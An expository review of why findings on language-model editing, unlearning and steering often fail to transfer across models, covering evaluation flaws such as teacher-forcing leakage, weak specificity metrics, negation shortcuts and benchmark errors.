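# Why findings about model editing and unlearning often fail to replicate across models

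## Editing, unlearning and steering, and what it means for a finding to fail on another model

Model editing, unlearning and steering are interventions, meaning deliberate changes to what a language model knows or does after it has been trained. Editing replaces a specific fact, such as the city where a company has its headquarters. Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge, such as everything about a private individual, while keeping the rest. Steering changes the model's internal calculations while it runs, without changing the stored model. Researchers want such interventions because retraining a large model from scratch for every outdated fact or deletion request would cost too much. There is also some legal pressure, since European data protection rules give individuals a right to have their personal data erased, as Ren, Xing and colleagues note in *SoK* (2025),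 a survey of unlearning.

Results in this field often depend on the model. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) used AlphaEdit, an editing method from 2025, to write 2,000 false facts into each of several models, then measured how often a model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The figure was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the same measure, Microsoft's Phi-3 scored 48.9%, compared with 46.4% before any editing and 50% for choosing between the two answers at random. On the three models in the original AlphaEdit paper, Suresh and Hariharan obtained almost exactly the published editing scores. Whether AlphaEdit counts as replicated therefore depends on which models are considered.

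### Weights, activations and the MLP block

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the model updates in a series of layers. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used in much of the early editing research, has 48 layers, while the larger GPT-J has 28.

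Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of one layer as a sum:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the token's hidden state after layer l. The term aₗ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term mₗ comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that handles one token at a time. The MLP uses one matrix to turn the hidden state into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple non-linear function, and uses a second matrix to bring the list back to the hidden state's length.

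The numbers in these matrices are weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Hidden states and other intermediate results are activations, which vary with the input. Editing and unlearning usually change weights, whereas steering changes activations.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the MLP works like a lookup table. Given a sentence about the Space Needle, the first matrix produces a key that identifies the subject, and the second returns a value that carries a fact about it, such as its location in Seattle. Much of the editing literature relies on this account. It also relies on the plain sum above, because a method that edits the MLP's output has to account for how the change affects the hidden state. Model families (models from one developer that share a design and training recipe, such as Llama 3 or Qwen 2.5) differ in these details. Some rescale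 the MLP's output before adding it, and some fuse two matrices that others store separately.

### The three interventions

Editing methods represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An edit changes only the object, so that (Gazi University, headquarters, Ankara) becomes (Gazi University, headquarters, Glasgow). In the dominant approach, locate-then-edit, researchers identify the layers that seem to hold the fact and then overwrite weights there. ROME, by Meng and colleagues, inserts one fact by changing the second MLP matrix in a single layer. Its successor, MEMIT, inserts thousands of facts and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit adds a constraint meant to keep each change out of the directions that other stored facts occupy. Other editors, such as GRACE, add a small memory and leave the original weights unchanged.

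Researchers grade an edit on three main scores. Efficacy is how often the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Paraphrase generalisation is how often it does so when the prompt is reworded. Specificity, also called locality, is how far answers to unrelated questions stay unchanged. Even a successful edit is narrow. Meng and colleagues point out that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answers about Seattle's landmarks, which need a second edit.

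Unlearning divides the training data into a forget set, which is to be removed, and a retain set, whose knowledge should survive. The result is judged against the retain model, which is trained without the forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call unlearning exact when the unlearned weights and the retain model's weights follow the same probability distribution, given the randomness in both procedures. Agreement between the two models on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition. Practical methods only approximate exact unlearning, and most combine a term that removes the forget set's influence with one that preserves everything else.

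Three methods come up again and again:

- Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and lowers the log-probability of the forget-set answers, with no floor at which the process stops.
- NPO (negative preference optimisation) minimises −(2/β) log σ(−β log r), where σ is the sigmoid function, β is a positive setting and r is the answer's current probability divided by its original one. As r approaches zero the loss flattens out, so the push weakens and the model degrades more slowly.
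- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) trains the model so that activations on forget-set text move towards a random vector, while activations on ordinary text stay near their old values.

Editing and unlearning have separate literatures, but *KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) treats both as one optimisation problem, which is to bring the model's answers to some questions near a target without changing its answers to any others. The target is a new fact for editing and a neutral response for unlearning. If they are the same problem, many of the same measurement errors should affect both.

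Steering, in its usual form, adds a vector v to the hidden state at a chosen layer:

h ← h + λv

The number λ sets the strength. To obtain v, researchers typically record activations while the model processes prompts that display the wanted behaviour. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called function vectors, which averages the output of selected attention heads over prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as giving the antonym of a word. Adding the vector to the hidden state on a new prompt with no examples should make the model produce antonyms. A related method, task vectors, replaces the hidden state instead of adding to it. Steering does not change the weights, so its effect lasts only while the vector is applied. Researchers choose the layer and the strength, and settings that suit one model may not suit another.

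### The benchmarks

Two datasets dominate research on editing. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records, each used to test whether an editor can make a model state something false. One record changes the completion of "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rewordings, which test whether the edit generalises to paraphrases, and ten prompts about other organisations based in Ankara, such as the airline AnadoluJet, whose answers should not change. ZsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) uses true facts instead. One record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58, a tank, was commissioned (1958), a rewording of that question, and an unrelated question about the date the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended. Because ZsRE draws the unrelated question at random, Meng and colleagues considered its specificity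 score a poor detector of damage, which is more likely to show up on neighbouring facts. An editor can therefore score well on specificity in ZsRE even if CounterFact shows that it damages neighbouring facts.

In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning on knowledge that no model could already have had. They used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors with 20 questions and answers each, trained models on the full set, and then tested how well unlearning methods could remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. For example, the correct answer to a question about Carmen Montenegro's main genre is historical fiction, and a false alternative used for comparison is romance. Since the invented authors enter the model only through this short training run, training a retain model on just the remaining authors takes little compute. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto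 testbed for unlearning in language models.

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has no such reference model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, while leaving out the most sensitive information. One sample question asks which of four mutations often arises in a stretch of the poliovirus genome as the virus adapts to cell culture. Nobody can identify all the documents behind a model's knowledge of virology in order to retrain without them, so success means scoring near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, with little loss on MMLU, a broad exam-style test. WMDP therefore compares the unlearned model with random guessing, whereas TOFU compares it with a specific other model.

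MUSE (machine unlearning six-way evaluation), which Shi and colleagues published in 2024, targets whole texts, which are news articles in one version and the Harry Potter books in the other. A typical item gives the model the start of a passage and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original.

Researchers tend to keep testing on the models a benchmark was first run on. Maini and colleagues ran TOFU on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, and Li and colleagues ran WMDP on Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still tested a new unlearning method for WMDP on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B. Reusing old models makes papers comparable, but a method can collect years of favourable results without anyone learning how it behaves on a current model.

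### Reproduction, robustness check and transfer

People who say that a result did not replicate may mean that it failed any of three kinds of test. A reproduction repeats a study with the same models, data, code and metrics. A robustness check keeps the model but changes the metric, prompt or test. A transfer test checks whether the finding holds on models that the original study did not include.

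Suppose a paper reports that method M makes model A forget a group of fictitious authors, reducing its accuracy on questions about them from 90% to 5%.

A second team runs the published code on model A and gets 40%. The authors had released an old scoring script, which counts blank responses as correct. When the team measures the probability of the right answer instead, the forgetting is clear on models A, B and C. The reproduction failed, but the robustness check and the transfer test succeeded.

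Or suppose the code runs as described and gives 5% on A, B and C. Then someone gives model A four options per question, and it picks the right one 80% of the time. The reproduction and the transfer test both succeed by the paper's own metric, but the finding fails a robustness check.

Finally, the finding may hold on model A and fail only to transfer. In this case, running the code gives 5% accuracy on model A and the multiple-choice score is no better than guessing, but accuracy on model B stays at 85%.

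A reader who hears that M "did not replicate" cannot tell which of these happened. In the first case, the script needs correcting. In the second, M may not make any model forget. In the third, the claim still holds for model A but is limited to that model until someone finds out what is different about B. AlphaEdit on Phi-3 resembles the third case.

A finding can also transfer only in part. *MedKIT* (2026), which tested ways of updating medical knowledge, found that in every model family, methods that did well on the updated fact generally gained little on questions that used the fact in other ways. The size of the effect sometimes differed between models, however. On one class of applied questions, weight-editing methods lowered scores by around 3 to 4 percentage points in Gemma models and by up to 35 in Qwen-3. A failure to transfer can be welcome when the original finding was a limitation.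 *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) applied several older editing methods to recent models in ordinary chat use and found that the edits generalised unexpectedly well, although weak generalisation had for years seemed to be a property of the methods.

### A claim with six slots

Stating a finding's method, model, data, metric, recovery test and amount of change clears up much of this confusion. A recovery test is an attempt to bring back unlearned knowledge by prompting, further training or compressing the weights. The table lists all six items for one result from Li and colleagues, who used CUT, a forerunner of RMU.

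| Slot | What belongs in it | Example from Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The intervention and its code version | CUT, which updates three adjacent layers |
| Model | The exact set of weights | Zephyr-7B-beta |
| Data | What to remove or change, what to keep, what to test on | Biology papers to forget, Wikipedia text to retain, WMDP biosecurity questions as the test |
| Metric | How a response becomes a score | Share of questions on which the correct letter gets the highest score |
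| Recovery test | Any attempt to bring the knowledge back | None behind this figure |
| Amount of change | Number of facts, strength or duration | Strength coefficient of 50, retain-loss weight of 5,000 |

With these entries, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3%. In the same paper, cybersecurity knowledge removed from Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr derives, came back after further training on cybersecurity text. The two results don't contradict each other because their slots differ, notably the one for the recovery test.

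In general, two papers contradict each other only if all six slots match. *ALOE* (2026), which introduces a rival editor, reports that AlphaEdit's efficacy on Qwen3-8B dropped well below the new method's. This result and the 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B can both be right, because the models differ in generation and size, and the amount of editing differs too. *ALOE* used streams of at most 1,301 edits, while the Qwen2.5-3B result came from 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The worse score goes with the smaller number of edits, so the count alone is unlikely to explain the gap, and the model is the first explanation to consider. AlphaEdit may also have been tuned less carefully in *ALOE*, where it was the baseline for a competing method.

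How much a model is changed is easy to overlook because it seems like a detail of the set-up. Suresh and Hariharan measured AlphaEdit's efficacy on Llama3-8B, one of the method's original test models, and found that it was 99% after 2,000 edits and 49% after 5,000.

Even when all six slots match, two numbers can differ by chance. Each Phi-3 percentage above has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the rise from 46.4% to 48.9% may be chance.

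Findings can still be refuted under this rule, even though an author can always reply that the new test changed a slot. Papers seldom state their conclusions with all six slots filled, and a claim with an open slot covers everything that could go into it. AlphaEdit's central claim, for example, is a theoretical guarantee that edits leave preserved knowledge undisturbed, but it names no model. A failure on Phi-3 therefore does count against the claim, while every editing score in the original paper stands. An author who narrows the claim to the filled-in version keeps a true statement, but a much less valuable one, since hardly anyone wants to write 2,000 falsehoods into GPT-J for its own sake.

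Large studies also vary some parts of an experiment more than others. Luo and colleagues tested 13 models from 6 families, ranging from 1 billion to 123 billion parameters, but used only one editing method and one unlearning method, so their results provide little evidence about other methods. Da Silva and colleagues tested steering on up to 36 models from 14 families because the original steering studies had covered only a handful.

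A result may change from one model to the next partly because of how it is measured. Two papers can use different metrics under one name. The evaluation can leak the right answer to the model, for instance by supplying the correct earlier tokens while it scores the later ones. Researchers can also choose a recovery test that is too weak to find what remains after unlearning. Faults in released code can raise or lower a score, and an editing formula may assume an architecture that the new model lacks. Training may leave the same fact in different layers of different models, or more closely linked to related facts, and scale may change this further. Even models of identical design could differ because of the training seed, the random starting point of the run that produced each model. With only two or three models in a study, researchers can mistake a peculiarity of those models for a general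 pattern. Several of these causes can act at once. For example, a code fault can hide an architectural mismatch until someone repairs the code.

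## What counts as a successful edit

The same edited models can score very differently depending on how researchers mark their answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that edited models gave the new answer 95.6% of the time on average under the marking scheme common in editing papers. When the models generated answers freely, with no preset stopping point, the average fell to 38.9%. This is a failed robustness check because the models and edits were the same in both tests.

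Yang and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, WISE, FT-M and MEND on Llama-2-7B-chat, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They left out only MEND on Llama-3-8B, because the architecture was incompatible. WISE, like GRACE, adds a memory, along with a router that selects which questions use it. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning on the new answer, and MEND trains a second network to convert fine-tuning gradients into a weight change. Each edit started from the original model so that edits could not interfere with one another.

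They used ZsRE, CounterFact and QAEdit, a new set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. They tested each model only on the QAEdit questions it had answered wrongly before editing, so that existing knowledge would not count as a successful edit. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the six methods corrected 38.5% of these errors on average, whereas earlier papers had reported near-perfect results. The difficulty of QAEdit explains little of this gap, because the change of marking scheme also cut average efficacy on the older benchmarks, from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

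### Input, generation, truncation and scoring

Yang and colleagues divide an evaluation into four parts. The input is the prompt, which is the question with or without an instruction in front of it. Generation is how the model produces its answer. With teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct earlier tokens at every step, whereas in free generation the model continues from its own output. Truncation determines where the answer ends, either at the length of the correct answer or where the model stops. Scoring rates the result, for instance by the share of tokens that match the correct answer or by the verdict of a second language model.

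Their worked example is the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The edit was supposed to teach the model the answer "BC Jean and Toby Gad", which the example treats as five tokens. It failed, and in free generation the model answers "Beyoncé is the writer". Under teacher forcing the same model produces this:

| Position | Correct tokens supplied | Model's prediction | Target | Match |
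|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Beyoncé | BC | no |
| 2 | BC | Jean | Jean | yes |
| 3 | BC Jean | is | and | no |
| 4 | BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | yes |
| 5 | BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | yes |

Three of the five tokens match, so the edit scores 60%. The model named the wrong person at the first step, but the evaluator replaced the mistake with "BC" before the next step. By the last step, the model only had to supply a surname after "BC Jean and Toby". The evaluation also stopped after five tokens because the correct answer has five, which is a second form of leakage. In free generation, the judge gives the answer zero. The problem is worse for longer answers, since a model that gets only the first of ten tokens wrong scores 90%.

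Cutting the output at the target's length hides a different kind of error, which appears after the target answer. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen when asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, but then kept repeating his name. Another wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" when asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon. The evaluator scores only "April 1st" and counts the edit as a success.

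To find out how much each part matters, Yang and colleagues ran controlled comparisons on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results can be arranged so that each row makes one further change to the evaluation (efficacy in %):

| Evaluation | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question, teacher forcing, target length, token match | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
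| Instruction added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Free generation replaces teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge replaces token match | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model stops by itself | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

Every method except GRACE loses the most points in the last row. Teacher forcing fixes both the answer's length and its earlier tokens, so the losses in the third and fifth rows are both attributable to it. Those two rows account for 31 of the 43 points that ROME loses.

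By contrast, adding one line of instruction lowered GRACE's score by 59 points even with teacher forcing still on, probably because GRACE looks up its stored edits by the model's activations, which a new prompt changes. Yang and colleagues attribute the collapse of both GRACE and WISE mainly to wrong text that follows a correct answer. That explanation fits WISE, but GRACE had already fallen to 0.3% with the extra text cut off.

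The size of each loss also depends on the order of the changes, so there is no single figure for the effect of truncation. Letting the model stop by itself lowered ROME's score by 48 points instead of 23 when the prompt was a bare question without the instruction, which helps the model end its answer.

Not every failure in the last row is clearly a failure of editing. When asked for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, one model began with the target answer, Mary Kom, then added that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. Yang and colleagues class this as irrelevant information, though a reader could still pick out the name. The 39% figure is a reasonable estimate of how often a user would get a clean answer, but it probably understates how often the new fact is in the model.

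### When the ranking of methods changes

Stricter marking lowers some methods' scores much more than others, so papers that compare methods under lenient marking can reach the wrong conclusions. On QAEdit with Llama-2-7B-chat, WISE (99.8%) and GRACE (98.3%) ranked second and third of six methods under teacher forcing, ahead of ROME (95.5%). In free generation they ranked fifth and sixth, with 21.6% and 1.2%, while ROME scored 58.5%. GRACE scored between 0.8% and 3.6% in free generation on all nine combinations of model and dataset, while WISE ranged from 2.4% on QAEdit with Mistral-7B to 52.1% on CounterFact with Llama-2-7B-chat.

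The ranking of editors also depends on the model. On ZsRE in free generation, MEND scored 28.8% on Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 74.1% for ROME. On Mistral-7B, MEND was the best of the six editors at 71.9%, compared with 60.8% for ROME. On QAEdit, FT-M scored about 3 points higher than ROME on Llama-2-7B-chat but 13 points lower on Llama-3-8B. Researchers who tested only one model would therefore have recommended different editors depending on which model they chose, even if they had scored the answers correctly.

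Sometimes a method ranks low because of how researchers ran it. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes fine-tuning's poor record to a flawed training procedure in earlier comparisons, which finished training on one fact before starting on the next. Fine-tuning became a competitive editing method when it was run the ordinary way, with repeated passes over the whole set of facts.

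In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE and scored the results in three ways. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 96% under teacher forcing, 78% when the free output had to match the answer exactly, and 84% with a language model as judge. On the same measures, a newer editor, UltraEdit, scored 90%, 59% and 57%, and the unedited model scored 46%, 18% and 34%. UltraEdit therefore gained only 44 points under teacher forcing, so a paper that reports its 90% without the baseline can make it look about twice as effective as it was.

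Scoring with a judge also has problems. A third editor, RLEdit, scored 73% on exact match but only 59% with the judge, although the judge accepts rewordings and so should be more lenient. Gu and colleagues point out that most correct answers in these datasets have fewer than five tokens, while common set-ups give the judge up to 512 tokens of output. The judge may therefore be penalising text after the answer.

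Suresh and Hariharan obtained 99.8% for AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-3B using another measure, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. A model can meet this condition and still output a third answer that is more probable than both. So 99.8% on this measure and 78% on exact match could describe equally good edits.

But marking does not explain every failure. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model one after another, average success on QAEdit across six methods fell to about 9%. FT-M scored 40.5%, and the other five averaged roughly 3%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, ROME and MEMIT scored only 11.4% and 5.7% even under teacher forcing, so the edits had damaged the model. WISE still appeared to work under teacher forcing, where it scored 80.2%, but it scored 19.5% in free generation.

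Batch size also mattered. MEMIT did best when it made all the edits at once, and FT-M when it made them one at a time. Reporting a result "after 1,000 edits" therefore doesn't fully describe how much the model has changed.

These criticisms have only partly changed practice. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (September 2026) states that teacher forcing overestimates how usable the edited knowledge is, and adds multiple-choice and multi-step questions. But *KLOD* (August 2026), another editing paper, still uses teacher forcing and token-level accuracy, following the popular EasyEdit toolkit, which it cites. Efficacy scores from the two papers are not comparable.

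### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Even a model that gives the new answer freely may have learned only to produce a certain word after a certain name. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with negation. In one example, a model correctly gives the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as French, and an editor changes it to English. The edited model then has to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If it had learned the new fact, "English" should now be an unlikely continuation.

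They also reversed the edit, teaching the model that her mother tongue is not English and then asking what her mother tongue is. The team tested the resulting four combinations of edit and prompt with nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table shows the percentage of cases in which models edited with AlphaEdit produced the target word. This percentage should be high in the first and third rows and low in the others.

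| Edit / prompt | Llama-3, CounterFact | Llama-3, ZsRE | Llama-3, Wiki-Counterfact | Qwen2.5, CounterFact | Qwen2.5, Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" / "is" | 95.6 | 94.2 | 65.4 | 86.0 | 42.0 |
| "is" / "is not" | 73.1 | 87.5 | 4.2 | 63.4 | 9.2 |
| "is not" / "is not" | 96.0 | 93.6 | 64.2 | 93.0 | 34.0 |
| "is not" / "is" | 83.0 | 86.8 | 36.2 | 79.6 | 27.6 |

On CounterFact and ZsRE, the word "not" made fairly little difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that the editors rely on shortcuts, linking a subject to a target word regardless of how the sentence relates them. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen output.

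The second row is weaker evidence than it seems. Before a counterfactual edit, "is not English" is a true statement about Darrieux, so an unedited model might sometimes complete the sentence that way, and the main results don't include a baseline rate to subtract. The fourth row avoids this problem because an unedited model that knows the fact says "French". Yet after AlphaEdit had taught Llama-3 that statements like "is English" were false, the model asserted them 83% of the time.

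Liu and colleagues' results for Wiki-Counterfact do not support their claim that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets. With Llama-3, the nine methods produced the target only 4% to 8% of the time after "is not", against 65% to 78% after "is". The shortcut account will remain incomplete until someone finds out what about this dataset lets the edited models respond correctly to the negation.

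In a second test, the team asked the edited Qwen2.5 model whether statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" were true or false. After MEMIT edits on CounterFact, the model's accuracy was 37%, although efficacy was 93%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was still judging most of the edited facts to be false rather than answering at random. Accuracy was sometimes higher than efficacy, as with the EMMET editor on MQuAKE, a set of facts for multi-step questions, where accuracy was 74% and efficacy was 38%.

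Gu and colleagues found a similar split when they made Llama-3-8B-Instruct choose between the old and the new answer. In one case, the edited model wrote "DC Universe", as intended, but picked the old answer, "New Gods", when given both options. An edit may work for open questions but fail when the model must choose between answers, so a claim of success needs to specify the kind of question tested.

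### Specificity scores that barely respond to damage

Specificity is harder to measure than efficacy because the evaluator has to detect unintended changes. Evaluators usually ask the edited model questions unrelated to the edit and compare its answers with correct answers from a dataset. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) first applied this test to an unedited model.

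In one evaluation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 2,000 specificity questions from ZsRE. According to a judge model, only 33% of its answers agreed with the dataset. Even on those questions, its output matched the reference wording exactly only 0.5% of the time, because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. Under teacher forcing, where the evaluator supplies the preceding words of the reference answer, it scored 40.6% on known facts and 37.6% on unknown ones. Once the evaluator has supplied "Massachusetts", most models will continue with "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Because the score is nearly the same for known and unknown facts, it cannot show whether an edit has destroyed any knowledge.

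CounterFact uses a more lenient test, which requires only that the old answer remain more probable than the new one on neighbouring questions. A model can pass even if its predictions on those questions have changed a lot, as long as they have not shifted towards the new answer.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the edited model with its former self. For a question q, they take the k tokens most likely to come next before the edit, S(q), and after it, S*(q), and compute the overlap:

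overlap = |S(q) ∩ S*(q)| / k

They then varied MEMIT's setting for protecting existing knowledge by four orders of magnitude. As the protection weakened, the lenient test score on CounterFact fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%, while the overlap for the single most likely token fell from 95% to 74%. On ZsRE, this overlap fell from 83% to 29%. Specificity under teacher forcing rose over the same range from 39.4% to 42.9%, compared with 38.5% for the unedited model. By that measure, weaker protection preserved unrelated knowledge better, probably because thousands of edits with short answers taught the model to reply in the dataset's style.

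The choice of metric can reverse a comparison between editors. On ZsRE, AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT on specificity under teacher forcing (45.3% to 43.3%) but lower on overlap (33% to 46%). After editing with RLEdit, the model's most likely next token was the same as before on fewer than 2% of questions, although a score of 36.7% under teacher forcing made the model seem almost unchanged. The team ranked ten editors on each of the two datasets and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.10 for the usual specificity metrics and 0.82 for the new ones.

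The overlap measure also has a weakness, because it covers only the first token after the question. A model that used to begin "The capital is" and now begins "Paris" counts as changed, though it has lost no knowledge. Some of the damage measured on ZsRE may be harmless changes like this. An editor that does nothing also gets a perfect overlap score. On CounterFact, WISE had the highest overlap of the ten editors, 98%, but an efficacy of 18%.

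A model can also lose abilities without the loss showing up in questions about individual facts. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, made 1,000 sequential edits with published settings. In three of five pairings of model and method, the score on the exam-style test MMLU fell to chance, while efficacy stayed at 100% and specificity showed no sign of damage.

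Other damage can also leave MMLU scores unchanged. Anand tested whether edited models could still decide when to rely on a retrieved document instead of their own memory, using unedited facts. In the quarter of decisions where a model was most confident, the error rate rose from 22% to 34%, with no loss of general capability.

### Safe output that means nothing

Researchers also use editing to make models refuse harmful requests. They usually measure success with a classifier that labels each response safe or unsafe. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that many of the "safe" responses were strings such as "Car. Car. Car. Car." The label was correct because the text contained nothing harmful, but the model had lost the ability to answer. They call this pseudo-detoxification.

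They tested two methods on six models. DINM compares activations for safe and unsafe responses to find the layers to edit, while FT-M is the fine-tuning method that Yang and colleagues also used. After DINM edits on 50 test items, nearly all unsafe responses had disappeared. But Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B produced almost nothing except repetition, and only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable degeneration. With FT-M, Qwen2-7B degenerated as well. The success was therefore specific to one combination of model and method, and a paper that tested DINM only on Qwen2-7B could have attributed it to the method alone.

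Higher learning rates and more editing steps generally reduced unsafe responses but increased repetition, so Dong and colleagues counted both as failures and chose new settings for each model on that basis. When they edited ten harmful behaviours into refusals one after another, failures fell steadily only in Llama-2-7B. Qwen2-7B got worse after the eighth edit. Across nine languages, only Qwen2-7B with DINM improved consistently, and the other models did especially badly in Bengali and Hindi.

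The samples were small, and the sequence of ten edits ran in a single random order, so the ranking of the models could change. The metric is flawed regardless of the ranking, because a broken model will also do well on any score that rewards the absence of something. Unlearning has the same problem when success means that an answer no longer appears.

### Multi-step questions and ordinary conversation

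Stricter tests have mostly made editing look worse, but older tests may have been too pessimistic about whether models use edited facts to answer related questions. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the model should also change its answer about who is married to the prime minister. *MQuAKE* (2023) introduced a benchmark of such multi-hop questions, which require two to four facts in sequence. GPT-J answered 43.4% of them correctly before editing, but only 7.6% after ROME had changed the relevant facts. Results like this convinced many researchers that edited facts stay isolated.

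The benchmark has errors. Researchers usually test on a subset of 3,000 cases, each with its own edits, and often apply all the edits together. *DeepEdit* (2024) showed that the edits in one case can then change the correct answer in another, making 998 of the 3,000 listed answers wrong. *MQuAKE-Remastered* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found the same number. It also found two edits that directly contradict each other, one naming Nintendo as the manufacturer of the Ford Mustang and the other naming Fiat.

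In 672 cases, every version of the question leaves out a step. For example, one question should ask about the religion of Albert Mohler's employer but asks about Mohler's own religion, so editing the employer should not change the answer. Depending on how many edits a study applies, a perfect editor could lose up to a third of its marks because of the conflicts alone.

Zhong and colleagues give a still higher figure for MQuAKE-T, the part of the benchmark built on real changes over time. When 100 cases are edited, 76% of all its cases have wrong answers, but the affected cases are unedited ones, and most papers test only edited cases. Zhong and colleagues also found that many methods exploited quirks of the original dataset, which is more worrying for past comparisons. Their own simple method, which used none of these quirks, did better than the existing ones on the corrected data.

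Errors on this scale can distort a ranking, but they are too few to explain a score of 7.6%. The test format may matter more. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, from October 2026, points out that the usual tests give the model an unfinished sentence, such as one that stops just before naming the job of a man's father, and check the next tokens under teacher forcing. The model has to answer immediately, whereas in a conversation it can first state the edited fact and then reason from it.

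The researchers edited false facts into recent chat models and asked them multi-hop questions as a user would, without special prompting. A judge model rated how well each response agreed with the new fact from 0 to 5. The team rescaled these ratings to be out of 100, so the scores are not percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
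| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

ROME and MEMIT, the two older locate-then-edit methods, did well on all three models, while fine-tuning and MEND did well only on Qwen3.5-9B. Most responses were either fully right or fully wrong. With ROME on Qwen3.5-9B, 57% received the top rating and 24% received zero. Of the correct answers, 81% worked through the steps in order, similar to 75% of the unedited model's correct answers. Human raters largely agreed with the judge. But as a side effect, the edited models often gave the new answer to other questions about the subject.

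The researchers attribute the improvement to the stronger reasoning of recent models, and MEMIT's scores are indeed higher on more capable models. But MEMIT already scored 47 on Qwen1.5-0.5B, the weakest model they tested and about a twelfth the size of GPT-J. This suggests that the conversational format and the more forgiving scoring contribute a good deal. Since the models, questions, prompt format and scoring all differ from the 2023 experiment, nobody can yet say how much each one matters. Running the new test on GPT-J and the old one on Qwen3.5-9B would help.

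The October result is compatible with the drop that Yang and colleagues found. In their free-generation test, ROME corrected 56% to 69% of the QAEdit errors, depending on the model. The scales differ, but in both studies the editor worked more often than not when the model answered in full sentences. Teacher forcing overstated its success on direct questions, and sentence completion probably understated its success on multi-hop ones.

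Reasoning does not always help an edit, though. *CRANE* (2026) tested models that reason step by step about images. In one example, an edit about a building scored near-perfectly under teacher forcing. When the model answered freely, it identified the building in the picture as UNAM, the Mexican university, explicitly rejected the edited fact in its reasoning, and gave the old answer.

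## What counts as forgetting

A wrong answer, a refusal and a string of nonsense all omit the information that unlearning was meant to remove, and they get the same score on many metrics. Researchers also use "forgetting" for three different outcomes, and a method can achieve one but not the others.

### Three outcomes with one name

In the strictest sense, a model has forgotten the forget set if it behaves like the retain model, which was trained without that data. A different standard requires only that the model be unable to give the answer. WMDP, which has no retain model, sets this kind of standard. The least demanding standard is that the model declines to answer. Several methods train the model to respond "I don't know" to questions about the forget set.

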